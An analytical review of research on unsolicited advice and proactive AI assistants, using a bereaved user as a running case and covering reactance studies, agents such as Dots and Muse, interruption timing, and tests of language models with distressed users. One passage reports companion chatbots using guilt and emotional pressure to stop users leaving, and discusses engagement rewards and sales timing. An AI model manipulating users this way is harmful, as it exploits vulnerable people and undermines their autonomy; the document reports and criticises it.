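People may also resist advice. Reactance is the urge to recover a freedom that seems under threat, and it can make the forbidden option more attractive. In *Reactance to Recommendations*, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) gave 130 students descriptions of four granola bars, two of them clearly better than the others, followed by an unrequested recommendation. When a health magazine advised against one of the better bars, 93% chose it, compared with 71% when the magazine recommended it. The warning also made the choice feel harder and less satisfying. By contrast, a recommendation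 from a stranger at a shopping mall made no significant difference.

Those percentages represent 13 of 14 students and 12 of 17, and this experiment had no group without a recommendation, so it can't show which message influenced people. Fitzsimons and Lehmann do draw the same conclusion from four experiments. In their account, backlash arises when advice contradicts a preference someone already holds, so suggesting a counsellor to the bereaved woman would be riskiest if she has already decided against one. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (2024), which reports an experiment with 955 people, supports the general theory, but its finding about advice is that advisers who experienced reactance gave worse advice.

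Recipients also guess at the adviser's motives. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Blaine Landis and Colin Fisher describe workplace research in which people more often saw unsolicited advice as self-serving, such as an attempt to show off or take control, and then ignored it. The same was true of advice from friends. Landis and Fisher suggest that advisers mention a time when they handled a similar situation badly, which an assistant can't honestly do. An assistant also belongs to a company, so a user could reasonably suspect a commercial motive when it names a counselling service.

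Advice may address the wrong problem. Asking questions first should reduce that risk, but Feng's experiment couldn't test this because it used the same advice throughout.

The least tested explanation is that stress narrows attention, leaving people too little to weigh a suggestion. None of these studies examined it directly. In the laboratory conversations, the content of advice mattered slightly more to coping when the problem was more serious, the opposite of what we would expect if serious trouble kept people from taking in advice. But that trend fell just short of statistical significance, and a student discussing a serious problem with a friend is in a very different state from someone whose father died that morning.

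### Matching what the person wants

People who describe a problem may want a solution, but Feng and Magen cite research showing that they may equally want sympathy or someone to listen. Even correct advice then fails to give them what they want. *In spite of good intentions* reports that patients complained about this. One said of people who gave advice, "all I want them to do is listen to me".

Other patients in the same study had the opposite complaint. They wanted information, but their doctors told them what to do without showing them how. An assistant that held back out of tact would have failed them in the same way. The interviews make it plausible that support works better when it matches what the person wants, but they don't measure how much better, or how often a listener can tell from a few sentences which kind someone wants.

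Giving too much support may do more harm than giving too little. Feng and Magen cite a study of married couples in which too much support, including unsolicited advice, was the greater risk to the marriage. A spouse's advice comes with years of history, so the finding is only a loose guide for chatbots.

A helper can avoid some of these problems by helping in a way the person doesn't notice. Most research finds unsolicited advice worse than solicited advice, but Feng and Magen cite experiments suggesting that indirect, subtle support can do people good. The likely reason is that people can't take help as a sign that they are failing to cope if they don't recognize it as help. In the bereaved woman's case, the assistant could write the email so that it asks her employer which forms she needs and when they are due, which would give her some of the checklist's benefit without advising her.

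The people with diabetes welcomed open encouragement, so the case for subtlety is stronger for practical help than for sympathy. When software writes an email in someone's name, she should be able to see the request it contains before she sends it. An assistant that steered her decisions without her knowledge would still threaten her freedom.

### Asking permission

Counsellors who use motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change, have a routine for offering advice without imposing it. The counsellor first asks what the person already knows or would like to know, and asks permission to share something. She then offers a small amount of information and asks what the person makes of it. With the bereaved woman, an assistant might ask whether she wants to know what has to happen this week, name the two tasks with deadlines, and ask whether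 either worries her.

A trial that compares motivational interviewing with ordinary counselling can't show whether asking permission matters, because the two differ in many other ways. *Advise with Permission?* (2017) tests permission separately, though outside motivational interviewing. Its two studies compared advice given after the recipient had accepted an offer of it, after the recipient had declined, and without asking.

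In the first study, people rated the advice they had declined as the worst and were the least willing to use it. Asking permission first had little advantage over just giving the advice. People intended to use permitted advice significantly more than volunteered advice only when the task was highly personal. Asking permission had a clearer advantage in the second study, whose participants were not students.

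Asking whether someone wants advice therefore seems most worthwhile for personal matters, which would include a death. An assistant that asks should also accept the answer, since asking and then ignoring a refusal did worse than not asking. Some of that difference may arise because people who decline advice don't want it, whether or not they are asked first.

The objection that a question is itself a burden remains unanswered, because ratings of the advice don't measure the effort of answering and leave out anyone the question would have put off altogether. A grieving person may struggle with even a small decision, and to answer an open question such as "What would help?" she has to work that out herself.

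A question about one specific thing, such as a list of this week's tasks, should be easier to answer. A written question also has an advantage, because she can ignore it more easily than a friend waiting for an answer. Both claims are guesses, but experiments on permission could easily test them.

### When waiting to be asked is the mistake

Landis and Fisher point out that people are often reluctant to ask for advice because asking can make them look dependent or ignorant. Culture affects this reluctance. *Did you really need to ask?* describes a study in which Asian Americans reported higher self-esteem and less stress after unsolicited support than after support they had requested, while European Americans did equally well with either. Possible reasons for the difference include fear of burdening others or straining relationships.

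*Solicitation matters* found that Japanese participants were much less likely to support someone close to them who had not asked for it, even when they knew the person was distressed. Those who held back were more hesitant than those who helped. Their restraint could easily have left people without support that would have helped them.

Unrequested help can be welcome in different cultures. *Social Support in Two Cultures* compared the United States and Japan. In an exploratory analysis, European Americans rated situations with unrequested, problem-focused support as the least stressful, and such support made them feel more competent. Feng and Magen cite research in which Russians gave unsolicited advice more often than European Americans and were more likely to see advice as part of a supportive relationship.

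Feng's 2014 experiment suggests that the order of the parts of a response matters in similar ways in the United States and China. Feng reports that Americans rated advice accompanied by sympathy 0.40 points higher than Chinese participants did. But Americans rated all the advice 0.47 points higher on average, and the effect of sympathy did not differ significantly between the countries. Feng also found that people who see themselves as more independent respond better to sympathy and questions, but this finding has a similar weakness, because those people also tended to rate advice in general more highly.

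An assistant shouldn't guess from a user's name or nationality whether she wants advice, because people within each group differ so much. Her reluctance to ask may matter less with a chatbot than with a friend, whose patience she could wear out. But she can't ask about something she doesn't know exists. If a benefit lapses unless she claims it within days, waiting for her to ask protects her feelings for the moment but may lose her the money, so the assistant should mention the deadline in one sentence and leave the rest of its advice until she wants it.

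## Field studies of assistants that speak unprompted

Personal agents that can look for a deadline without being asked went on general sale in autumn 2026. Their makers say much more about what these agents can do than about when people welcome hearing from them. The most detailed field evidence on that question comes from programmers. Their work has convenient stopping points, which a grieving person's evening may not have.

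### What Dots and Muse do unasked

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing dots* (September 29, 2026), describes Dots as "always-on agents". Each dot works inside ChatGPT, has its own cloud computer and browser, and keeps working after the user closes the conversation. Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026) reports that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Between conversations it can review those apps and run scheduled checks, though Southern's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (2026) reports that this unprompted research is read-only.

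The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are mostly about money and logistics. A dot might detect an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It might find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and request a refund once the user approves.

Few people would mind hearing about a cheaper television, but the bereaved woman might mind a suggestion to cancel her father's phone contract. Suppose she has connected her email and bank account, and three weeks after his death a dot detects that she is still paying for his phone. Cancelling would save her money, but she may be keeping the line so that she can hear his voicemail greeting, and the bill doesn't show whether she is.

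Meta launched its rival agent, Muse, three weeks before Dots, for people aged 18 and over, as ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports. Muse can order groceries or phone customer service for a user, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). It also books, buys and negotiates. These are mainly errands that users assign, so they are little evidence of how often Muse speaks first.

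OpenAI had already tried a simpler answer to the timing problem with Pulse, introduced in September 2025, which worked in the background and delivered its findings in one set of updates a day. The team showed Platformer examples such as ideas for Halloween costumes and pescatarian dishes at a restaurant where the user would soon be eating. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) cautioned that not everyone would want a proactive chatbot, and mentioned Clippy, Microsoft's old paper-clip assistant. People can read a daily set of updates when they like, but it doesn't help with a deadline that same afternoon. An agent that sends a notification whenever it finds something can alert them in time, but it has to choose when to send each one.

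Users of Dots can choose what a dot may do on its own, review its work, and pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules, in which users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that a new activity view lets people monitor, stop or redirect background tasks.

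Most of these controls govern actions. The read-only limit would stop a dot from cancelling the father's phone contract during its background research, but a message about the contract could still reach the woman at a bad time. Pausing the dot would prevent that, but she would have to think of it in the week her father died, and she would also lose the reminders she wanted.

*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, after first limiting them to the $100 plan. Wider access doesn't show how many unprompted messages people get or how many are unwelcome. Ortiz, a technology reporter who had been sceptical of agents, set up a dot without giving it any instructions and began receiving notifications that "honestly amazed" her. This is one person's experience, and she doesn't mention being in distress.

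OpenAI's LifeVal evaluation, which Forlini describes, tests agents on tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. An agent could do all of these perfectly and still interrupt the user at bad times, so LifeVal doesn't measure whether an agent's timing is welcome.

Running costs may have been limiting these products. OpenAI called Dots "compute-heavy" in November and has since moved tasks to cheaper models. It says one of them costs about a seventh as much as its predecessor on harder everyday tasks. When background checks are expensive, a company has a financial reason to run fewer of them. As checks get cheaper, surplus messages mainly use up the user's attention, which isn't an expense for the company.

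### Interruptions at breaks between subtasks

Twenty years before these products existed, researchers already had a good idea of when to interrupt office workers. In *Towards an Index of Opportunity* (2005), Shamsi Iqbal, Brian Bailey and two colleagues measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, as they worked through computer tasks. Effort dropped briefly at the boundaries between subtasks. A message should disrupt someone less when she has just finished a paragraph than when she is halfway through a sentence, because she has less to hold in mind.

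Iqbal and Bailey later tested this with real notifications in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Management on Users and Their Tasks* (2008). Their software held notifications until it detected a break in the work. People were less frustrated and reacted faster than when notifications arrived immediately. This is fairly direct evidence about timing, because the researchers controlled when notifications arrived. It concerns when people can be interrupted, though, not whether they wanted what the notifications offered.

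### Fifteen developers and 229 suggestions

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, applied the idea of natural breaks to ordinary working days. They built a feature called ProAIDE into Fleet, a code editor made by the software company JetBrains, and had professional developers use it for five days in their usual work. ProAIDE offered unprompted suggestions for improving code quality. It first showed a small notice, which the developer could open, dismiss or ignore.

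Three events triggered a notice. One was a commit, when a developer saves a finished set of changes to the project's history. The other two came in the middle of a task, when the developer sent the editor's AI a request too vague to act on or rejected an edit the AI had proposed.

| Trigger | What ProAIDE offered | Where the notice appeared | Notices | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | A review of the changes | Upper right corner | 155 | 52% |
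| Vague request | Guidance and further suggestions | Near the cursor | 35 | 46% |
| Rejected edit | An explanation or another approach | Near the cursor | 39 | 31% |

Developers dismissed 62% of the notices that followed a rejected edit. One said these felt "like advertisement". Developers received notices better after a commit, which one explained by saying he was "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code".

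Kuo and colleagues conclude that timing is key, and that suggestions do well at natural boundaries and badly in mid-task. I think the data support a narrower conclusion. Notices after a vague request also came in mid-task, and developers opened 46% of them. With only 35 such notices, the six-point gap between them and notices after commits could easily be chance. The case for boundaries therefore rests almost entirely on the notices after rejected edits. Those also differed from the notices after commits in a way unrelated to boundaries, because the AI was offering more help to a developer who had just turned it down.

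A more serious problem is that the researchers didn't randomize the timing. Each trigger came with its own kind of suggestion, and the commit notice appeared in a different part of the screen. The table therefore compares combinations of timing, content and placement rather than timing alone. Developers might prefer a review of finished code to a second attempt at a rejected edit, whenever it arrived. They also differ in how often they commit and how often they reject edits, so the three rows may reflect different people. The software logs were anonymous, and the researchers couldn't link them to the survey answers.

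A micro-randomized trial could separate these explanations. After each commit, the editor would randomly offer the review immediately, offer the same review in the same place twenty minutes later, or offer nothing. The no-offer condition matters because some developers would have asked for a review anyway.

A developer who opened a notice had only agreed to look at the suggestions, and might then have rejected all of them. In the final survey, only 27% of the 15 participants rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. Some participants still valued ProAIDE for catching things they had missed, such as an error that could occur when a program loaded a file.

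In the study, developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to respond to a suggestion when ProAIDE had started the exchange, compared with 101.4 seconds when they had started it themselves. The paper describes this as an advantage of "well-timed" suggestions. But the comparison is between volunteered and requested suggestions, so it doesn't show whether some moments are better than others for volunteering one.

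The requested and volunteered suggestions also differed in form. Example snippets, which a developer has to read and adapt, made up 42% of the 50 requested suggestions but only 15% of the 33 volunteered ones. The rest were patches that the editor could apply directly. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that this difference probably contributed to the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the mix alone would produce those averages only if patches took about 14 seconds and snippets about 222 seconds in both groups. People who ask for help may also have harder problems, and so need longer with either kind of suggestion.

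The reported p-value of 0.0016 is hard to interpret because the researchers used a test designed for paired measurements, such as the same person's times under two conditions. They drew 33 of the 50 requested sessions at random to get equal numbers, but that doesn't create pairs. The times also leave out suggestions that people read and abandoned, since the clock stopped only when a developer accepted or copied one. A quick acceptance may mean that the developer understood the change at once or that she didn't examine it closely.

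Developers' reactions stayed about the same over the five days, which the researchers take as a sign that repeated notices didn't tire people. But the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8. If the people who tired of ProAIDE stopped using it, the reactions of those who remained would look steady however irritating the notices were.

Despite all this, the comments are useful because they show how much people differ. The developer who compared notices to advertising was reacting to one that appeared after a rejected edit. Another developer wanted the editor to go further at that point and move him straight to the chat "without even asking me", so a single rule for that moment would annoy one of them.

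### SpotMe and the choice to stay silent

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* gives people more say over such rules. Its system, SpotMe, helps people explore a public dashboard of data on fatal police use of force in the United States. It can monitor the screen, speech and clicks, and at each point it stays silent, asks whether the person wants help, or helps directly.

Before building the assistant, the researchers ran a pilot in which a person secretly played the AI. This "wizard" watched 14 participants' screens, listened to them think aloud, and sent messages when help seemed useful. In one case, a participant read a figure as 70% when the chart showed 35%, and the wizard corrected the mistake. Participants took up the help in 38 of 70 unprompted interventions. The other 32 often failed because the help was mistimed or unwelcome, or because the wizard should have asked first or said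 nothing.

Nearly half of the interventions failed, even though the wizard was human, knew the dashboard well, and could hear people think aloud. The aim was to explore kinds of help, so a wizard trying only to pick good moments might have done better. Still, few assistants will ever have information this good, since people don't normally think aloud to a computer.

In the main study, 16 people used SpotMe, examined its decisions and then adjusted it. They could separately control what it perceived and how much it participated. Some left every channel of perception on but limited SpotMe to asking or staying silent. Someone who dislikes being interrupted may therefore still accept being observed, a preference that users couldn't express with a single "how proactive?" slider.

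SpotMe also had an audit view, which showed selected moments when the system had assessed whether to help and stayed silent. Participants could then see the silence as a decision and disagree with it. This partly lets people rate suggestions that the system withheld. The view would need careful handling with grieving users, because an entry saying that the assistant had decided not to mention a counsellor would still bring up the subject.

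Seeing what SpotMe used also led some participants to change how they clicked, highlighted and spoke so that the system could read them better, which the researchers call "legibility work". This does little harm on a dashboard. But a bereaved user who learned that the assistant waited for certain signs of readiness might start to supply or suppress them, which would make the signs less reliable.

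SpotMe's timing got good average ratings, but it could rush people who were still thinking, and one participant complained of "pressure." One remedy is to let people choose the timing. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* studied a version of this in which writers set the timing of their own AI partners over a week. This accommodates preferences that a general rule would override, but it can't show whether people choose well, and many participants in the toothbrushing trial chose poorly. The writing study and the toothbrushing trial also involve repeated activities, where people can correct a bad setting after a few days, which isn't possible for a one-time task such as arranging a parent's funeral.

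### Commercial uses of a receptive moment

An assistant can use the same estimate of when someone will listen, based on the same data, to time either advice or a sales pitch. It doesn't have to give that information to anyone else, because agents can now make the sale themselves. Muse and Dots can both make purchases for their users, and Ortiz reports that a feature called Wallet lets subscribers in the United States complete purchases inside ChatGPT with their approval.

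The conflict can arise without anyone intending it. Kuo and colleagues suggest that a future system could use reinforcement learning to find the best moments to interrupt, with the reward based on whether developers open or dismiss its notices. That seems harmless enough for code reviews, but in a consumer product the same reward would train a system to speak when people are likely to tap, whether because the message is useful or because they are lonely, bored or upset.

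In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion chatbots. About four in ten of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep users from leaving. Some tried to make users feel guilty, some hinted at something they would miss, and some were written as if the chatbot were physically holding them back.

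The researchers then tested such manipulative farewells in experiments with 3,300 adults in the United States. The farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The farewells also made them more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would give up the app.

A goodbye is about as clear a sign as text can give that a user isn't receptive, and these apps responded to it by trying harder to keep the user talking. Judging receptivity by replies would have made these users seem receptive, because angry messages count as replies. The "up to" figure describes the most effective tactic in an experiment, not a typical user's experience. The findings concern apps that sell companionship and are not evidence that Dots or Muse behave this way.

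Once the bereaved woman has her email, she types "thanks, goodnight", and the assistant answers that there is one more thing she should know about her father's pension. This is kind if a payment lapses on Friday, but if nothing is due for months, it is a ploy to keep her talking. A record of her reply would look much the same in either case.

Both companies have made relevant commitments. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, reports that Meta promises to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. If Meta keeps that promise, she should not see advertisements for headstones because she told Muse about the funeral. The promise doesn't by itself determine which florist Muse recommends, or whether it finds reasons to keep her talking.

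OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, commits OpenAI not to allow their use for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. That clearly covers making users feel guilty for saying goodbye. It is less clear whether it covers offering a paid service when someone is least able to say no, because the offer itself could be entirely accurate. The Model Spec also acknowledged that OpenAI's models did not yet fully follow it.

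Companies have strong financial reasons to test the limits of such principles. Forlini cites reports that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and is struggling to reach its latest funding target. This pressure doesn't prove misconduct, but it makes a general assurance less comforting than a rule outsiders can check.

One possible rule would let the assistant use estimates of receptivity to delay or cancel messages about a purchase, a subscription or further use of the product, but never to send them earlier. An auditor with access to the logs could test compliance by comparing when such messages arrived with the system's estimates about the user at the time. The company probably wouldn't adopt this rule on its own, because it would lose some sales.

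### From code reviews to bereavement

When a developer commits code, an assistant can infer that they are probably in a mood to review it. The closest equivalent in the bereaved woman's evening is sending the email to her employer. Going by the task-break experiments, the assistant should offer the funeral checklist then, because her mental effort should fall once the email is sent. But writing the email may also have kept her mind off the death. She could be ready for the next task or about to cry, and the assistant can't tell which from the fact that she sent an email at eleven at night.

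The stakes also differ, because a developer who dislikes a notice can close it and go back to work. None of these studies looked for harm that appeared weeks later, as it may have after the French condolence letters. The developers also used AI at least weekly, most of them several times a day, and had volunteered to try a new feature, so their 52% can't be used to estimate how many grieving people would open a similar offer. SpotMe's participants looked at data about violent deaths, which is closer in subject, but they hadn't known the people who died.

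Some of the design lessons carry over to other settings better than the numbers do. The developers who tried an early version of ProAIDE found it intrusive when the chat opened by itself, and preferred a small notice they could open or ignore. For the woman, that might be a single line under the email offering a list of this week's tasks.

I would also cautiously carry over the finding that suggestions were poorly received after rejected edits, because it agrees with the experiments on permission, in which people rated advice worst when they had already declined it. Suppose the user deletes the sentence asking for bereavement leave from the assistant's draft email. Under ProAIDE's rule, the assistant would treat the deletion as an unmet need and offer an explanation or another version. But she may have a reason for wanting to be at work on Monday, so the assistant should send back the shorter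 email.

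## Tests of language models with distressed users

Most tests of language models with distressed users simulate the user. One model plays the person in distress, a second replies, and often a third grades the conversation. Researchers can't arrange for people to receive terrible news just to compare how chatbots respond, whereas a company can test badly timed notices on programmers at work because the notices do little harm.

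### Seven synthetic caregivers

In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) used this method to count premature problem-solving directly. GPT-4.1 played seven people in Britain who had learned that day that a close relative had dementia and had no family or friends for support. The researchers gave each person a personality, a usual way of coping, and a level of resilience, confidence and resistance to being told what to do. Two of the seven differed only in gender, and another two only in age (59 and 91).

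Each caregiver talked with four models, for a total of 28 conversations of up to ten turns a side. GPT-5.4 graded the transcripts without seeing the profiles. It counted instances of premature problem-solving and of "rushing past emotion", defined as answering an emotional disclosure with a new question, topic or solution without first acknowledging the feeling.

| Model | Average words per reply | Words written per word from the caregiver | Premature problem-solving per conversation (95% interval) |
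|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 276 | 1.79 | 0.71 (0.29–1.29) |
| GPT-4.1 | 313 | 1.84 | 1.00 (0.43–1.71) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 354 | 1.88 | 0.71 (0.29–1.29) |
| Mistral Medium | 587 | 3.26 | 4.29 (3.00–5.14) |

The judge found no case of the models rushing past emotion in the 28 conversations. The models acknowledged the caregivers' feelings, but sometimes gave advice before finding out enough about the situation. In Feng's experiment with human advice, asking questions first helped the advice more than expressing sympathy first.

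Fonseca and colleagues worried about long replies as much as early advice, because acute stress reduces how much new information a person can take in. Almost nine in ten replies were longer than 160 words. The caregivers wrote a lot too. Dividing the length of the replies by the ratios in the table suggests that they averaged roughly 150 to 190 words a turn. Someone whose father died that morning may well write only 30 words, and if the replies stayed as long, they would be around ten times the length of her message.

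### Whether the four models failed alike

Fonseca and colleagues' figures for premature problem-solving don't support their conclusion that the four models "failed alike". Multiplying the averages per conversation by the seven conversations with each model gives 5 instances each for Claude and DeepSeek, 7 for GPT-4.1 and 30 for Mistral, so Mistral accounts for almost two thirds of the total. The difference between the models was statistically significant. Claude and DeepSeek must each have had at least two conversations without any instances. The conversations averaged about five replies, so Mistral advised too early in most of its replies and the other three models in about one in six.

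The coding of questions is consistent with this. It recorded no questions from Mistral in five of its seven conversations, but it allowed only one code per reply, so it could have missed a question that followed a reflection.

All four models wrote more than the caregivers, but the study had no human advisers for comparison. A counsellor answering by text might also write more than the client.

The researchers also could not distinguish the models' effects on the caregivers' feelings, but with seven caregivers per model, this is weak evidence that the effects were similar. The judge's estimate of negative emotion fell by 1.01 points on a five-point scale with GPT-4.1 and by 0.23 with Claude, a difference that would matter if it were real.

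Those estimates also show no sign that early advice made anyone feel worse. Negative emotion fell by 0.51 points with Mistral, more than with Claude, despite six times as much premature problem-solving. The judge rated Mistral lowest for supporting the caregivers' sense of autonomy, competence and connection, but the same judge had counted the early advice, so the two results are not independent. The study relies on clinical guidance to call early advice a failure, and the corresponding guidance for psychological first aid has hardly been tested.

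All of these results are limited by their use of simulated caregivers. Four models that read only the transcripts could recover much of each caregiver's profile (correlation 0.78, compared with 0.41 when the researchers removed the profile from the instructions). The caregivers therefore differed from one another in the intended ways, but they may not have reacted as real caregivers would. A simulated caregiver has no relative in the next room and is unlikely to stop reading halfway through a 587-word reply. GPT-4.1 also advised caregivers that it was itself playing, so an apparent improvement in mood may partly be one model repeating another's language.

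No person checked the judge's counts. GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as GPT-4.1, though it ranked DeepSeek first overall.

The models were also old by the time the researchers tested them, between June and August 2026. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. The tests used minimal instructions and the lightest content filtering available, so the apps people use may behave differently. The study is good evidence that capable models could advise too soon and that they differed greatly in how often they did, but it can't establish how often a current assistant does.

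### Models that keep asking

A test of newer models found almost the opposite fault. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) at the health company Sword Health sorted what therapists do into ten "moves", including inquiry, reflecting what the client has said, teaching about a problem, practising a skill and planning an action. Five licensed psychologists labelled 868 turns by human therapists, and the researchers built an automatic classifier that agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another.

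They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra the opening of a real therapy session and had each model write the therapist's next turn. All three asked questions much more often than the human therapists did. Sometimes, when the client had already said enough and the therapist moved on, the model asked for more about the same subject. The models also rarely taught clients about their problems.

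The models continued skills exercises, such as controlled breathing, that the human therapist had begun, but seldom started one themselves. When models played both therapist and client from the beginning, the sessions included almost no skills practice. GPT's behaviour changed the most in these sessions. It asked about half as many questions, reflected the client's words about three times as often, and was more inclined than the other models to plan actions.

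These results conflict less with those of Fonseca and colleagues than they seem to. Baldo and colleagues instructed their models to act as therapists, whereas the models advising the caregivers had almost no instructions. The two teams also measured different behaviors, and a model can show both by giving advice in its first reply and then spending too much of the next hour asking questions. Together, the studies suggest that telling a model to explore before advising could replace one timing error with another. The bereaved woman who wants an email by midnight would probably find five questions about her grief as intrusive as a funeral checklist.

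Baldo and colleagues also tried to change when the models used each move. They turned each move, such as asking, reflecting or teaching, into a tool that the model could call before writing, so that it chose a move as a separate step. This roughly halved the average gap between the models' mix of moves and the therapists'. Given four attempts at a turn, a model matched the therapist 63% of the time, up from 55%, where a match meant using a move that most of the psychologists had identified in the therapist's turn. Putting the same definitions of the moves into the written instructions had little effect.

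Even with the tools, practising a skill made up at most 2% of moves in model-led sessions. More importantly, the study used human therapists as a reference point without showing that their approach was ideal. Their sessions were spoken, they could see their clients, and the study did not measure whether anyone got better. Baldo and colleagues state that resembling therapists more closely doesn't make a model competent or safe, and they did not study crises.

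### Support over several turns

People often tell a chatbot about a problem piece by piece. Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) imitated this in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* by cutting 472 Reddit posts from people seeking support into short fragments. They sent the fragments one at a time to two small models whose internal workings they could inspect, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and labelled each reply by the kinds of support it contained. They also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to estimate the level of user distress the model represented at each turn.

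As estimated distress rose from none to moderate or higher, the share of Llama's replies that taught facts or skills fell from 35.8% to 8.3%. OLMo showed a similar decline. Both models also referred users to professionals or other resources more often, with an increase of 8.7 percentage points in Llama.

Llama gave actionable suggestions in 58.9% of its replies. That share did not change significantly as the distress it inferred in the user rose, although it explained less. OLMo gave less advice as inferred distress rose, by 11.8 points.

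Whether less teaching is an improvement depends on what the person wants. One post came from a 16-year-old whose girlfriend was pregnant. By the fourth fragment, he said he had no idea what to buy or where to find parenting courses. Llama gave general tips, such as staying calm, and told him he would be an amazing father. His distress came partly from not knowing what to do, so a rule that replaced information with comfort as distress rose would have withheld information just when he asked for it. When the researchers gave Llama his whole post at once, its reply combined sympathy with practical steps and looked well balanced.

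The sizes of these changes are uncertain. Llama's internal estimate of distress was rarely "none", so the 35.8% comes from a small number of replies. Another model did most of the labelling, and the fragments arrived in a fixed order regardless of the reply, so nobody could object to advice or change the subject. Models of this size are also far weaker than those most people use. The method generalizes best, because it can reveal drift in a conversation that a test of one reply would miss.

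### Judging one reply at a time

Other evaluations cover stronger models but test only one reply. *HEART*, a benchmark from February 2026, is the largest direct comparison with people. It took 300 unfinished conversations about subjects such as grief, exhaustion and conflict, and had both people and 16 models write the supporter's next message. Human raters who did not know the source preferred the model's message in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, with the rest tied.

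This is weak evidence about pacing, since nobody saw what the next message led to. One of the scoring criteria given to the model judges also rewards moving the conversation forward by asking a relevant question, offering a concrete next step or helping the person work out what they need. A judge could therefore give credit for a suggestion that comes a turn too early. Hippocratic AI co-wrote the study, and its own model came second.

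The most relevant conversations are the 20 in which the person seeking support was angry, sceptical or openly resisting help. The models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked in other conversations. People more often named the tension, for example by acknowledging the other person's frustration, or set a boundary. Leading models that had outperformed the average person in ordinary conversations only matched the average person in these. Twenty conversations are too few to settle the matter, but open resistance is the clearest sign in text that someone is unreceptive, and more problem-solving is a poor response to it.

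First replies especially test a model's pacing, because it knows least about the person at that point. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 to generate almost 9,000 first replies to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people either vented or wanted advice. The model answered each post once without a role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other models then judged whether each reply soothed the poster, offered a different view of events or endorsed the poster's own view.

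GPT-5.6 usually began reframing in its first reply. Offering another interpretation, explaining the person's reaction and gently disputing their moral judgement each appeared in 68% to 85% of these replies. The therapist role increased reframing and the friend role reduced it. Chi and colleagues treat reframing as a useful check on endorsement, since a friendly reply can entrench an unfair reading of a quarrel. But the person may not have asked for a different view of the quarrel, and the model offered one after a single message. The study did not measure whether offering it in a later reply would have been better.

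In a further test, 94 adults rated some of these replies. By majority view on each reply, they caught only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both identified, and they found the three roles about equally helpful. Ordinary raters can therefore miss differences in how replies affect a person's view of events. They might also miss bad timing, though a hurried suggestion could be easier to spot than misplaced agreement.

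### A trial with real people

The best evidence from actual users comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a randomized trial by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Limbic AI. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. The researchers questioned everyone again two to three weeks later.

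In the groups that discussed a problem, 75.6% of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice. They followed consequential suggestions about as often as trivial ones. People were most likely to follow advice about moderately severe problems, and less likely when the problem was milder or more severe. Of those who called their problem very severe, 62% still said they had followed the advice.

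Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the groups were equal. About 6–8% of people in every group got noticeably worse on short measures of depression or anxiety, with no sign that the advice was responsible.

People chose health, careers or relationships as their subject and the researchers instructed the chatbot to give advice about it, so the trial was not designed to test unsolicited advice. It also had no group in which the chatbot only listened to people's problems, so it can't show whether withholding advice would have been better. The lower scores straight afterwards could come from the advice or from spending 20 minutes on something unpleasant.

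The control group is more relevant to this question because the researchers did not instruct the chatbot to advise these people. It still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and 59.5% of the group later said they had followed its advice. Some had presumably asked for tips about their hobby, but the result still suggests that GPT-4o gave advice by default and that people often acted on unrequested advice.

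Most people in this trial said they didn't ignore the advice. This matters for the cost-benefit rule because the case for speaking freely often depends on people being able to ignore suggestions they don't want. The figures may be inflated, since participants were describing their own behaviour to the researchers who had arranged the advice. The figures also can't be applied directly to someone on the night of a death, because the sample came from the general public rather than people in crisis, and an extra filter removed harmful replies.

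### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Developers can also write down when a model should suggest help. The goals of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) include empowering users and preventing serious harm to them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI called the spec its formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists rules headed "Support users in mental health discussions" and "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

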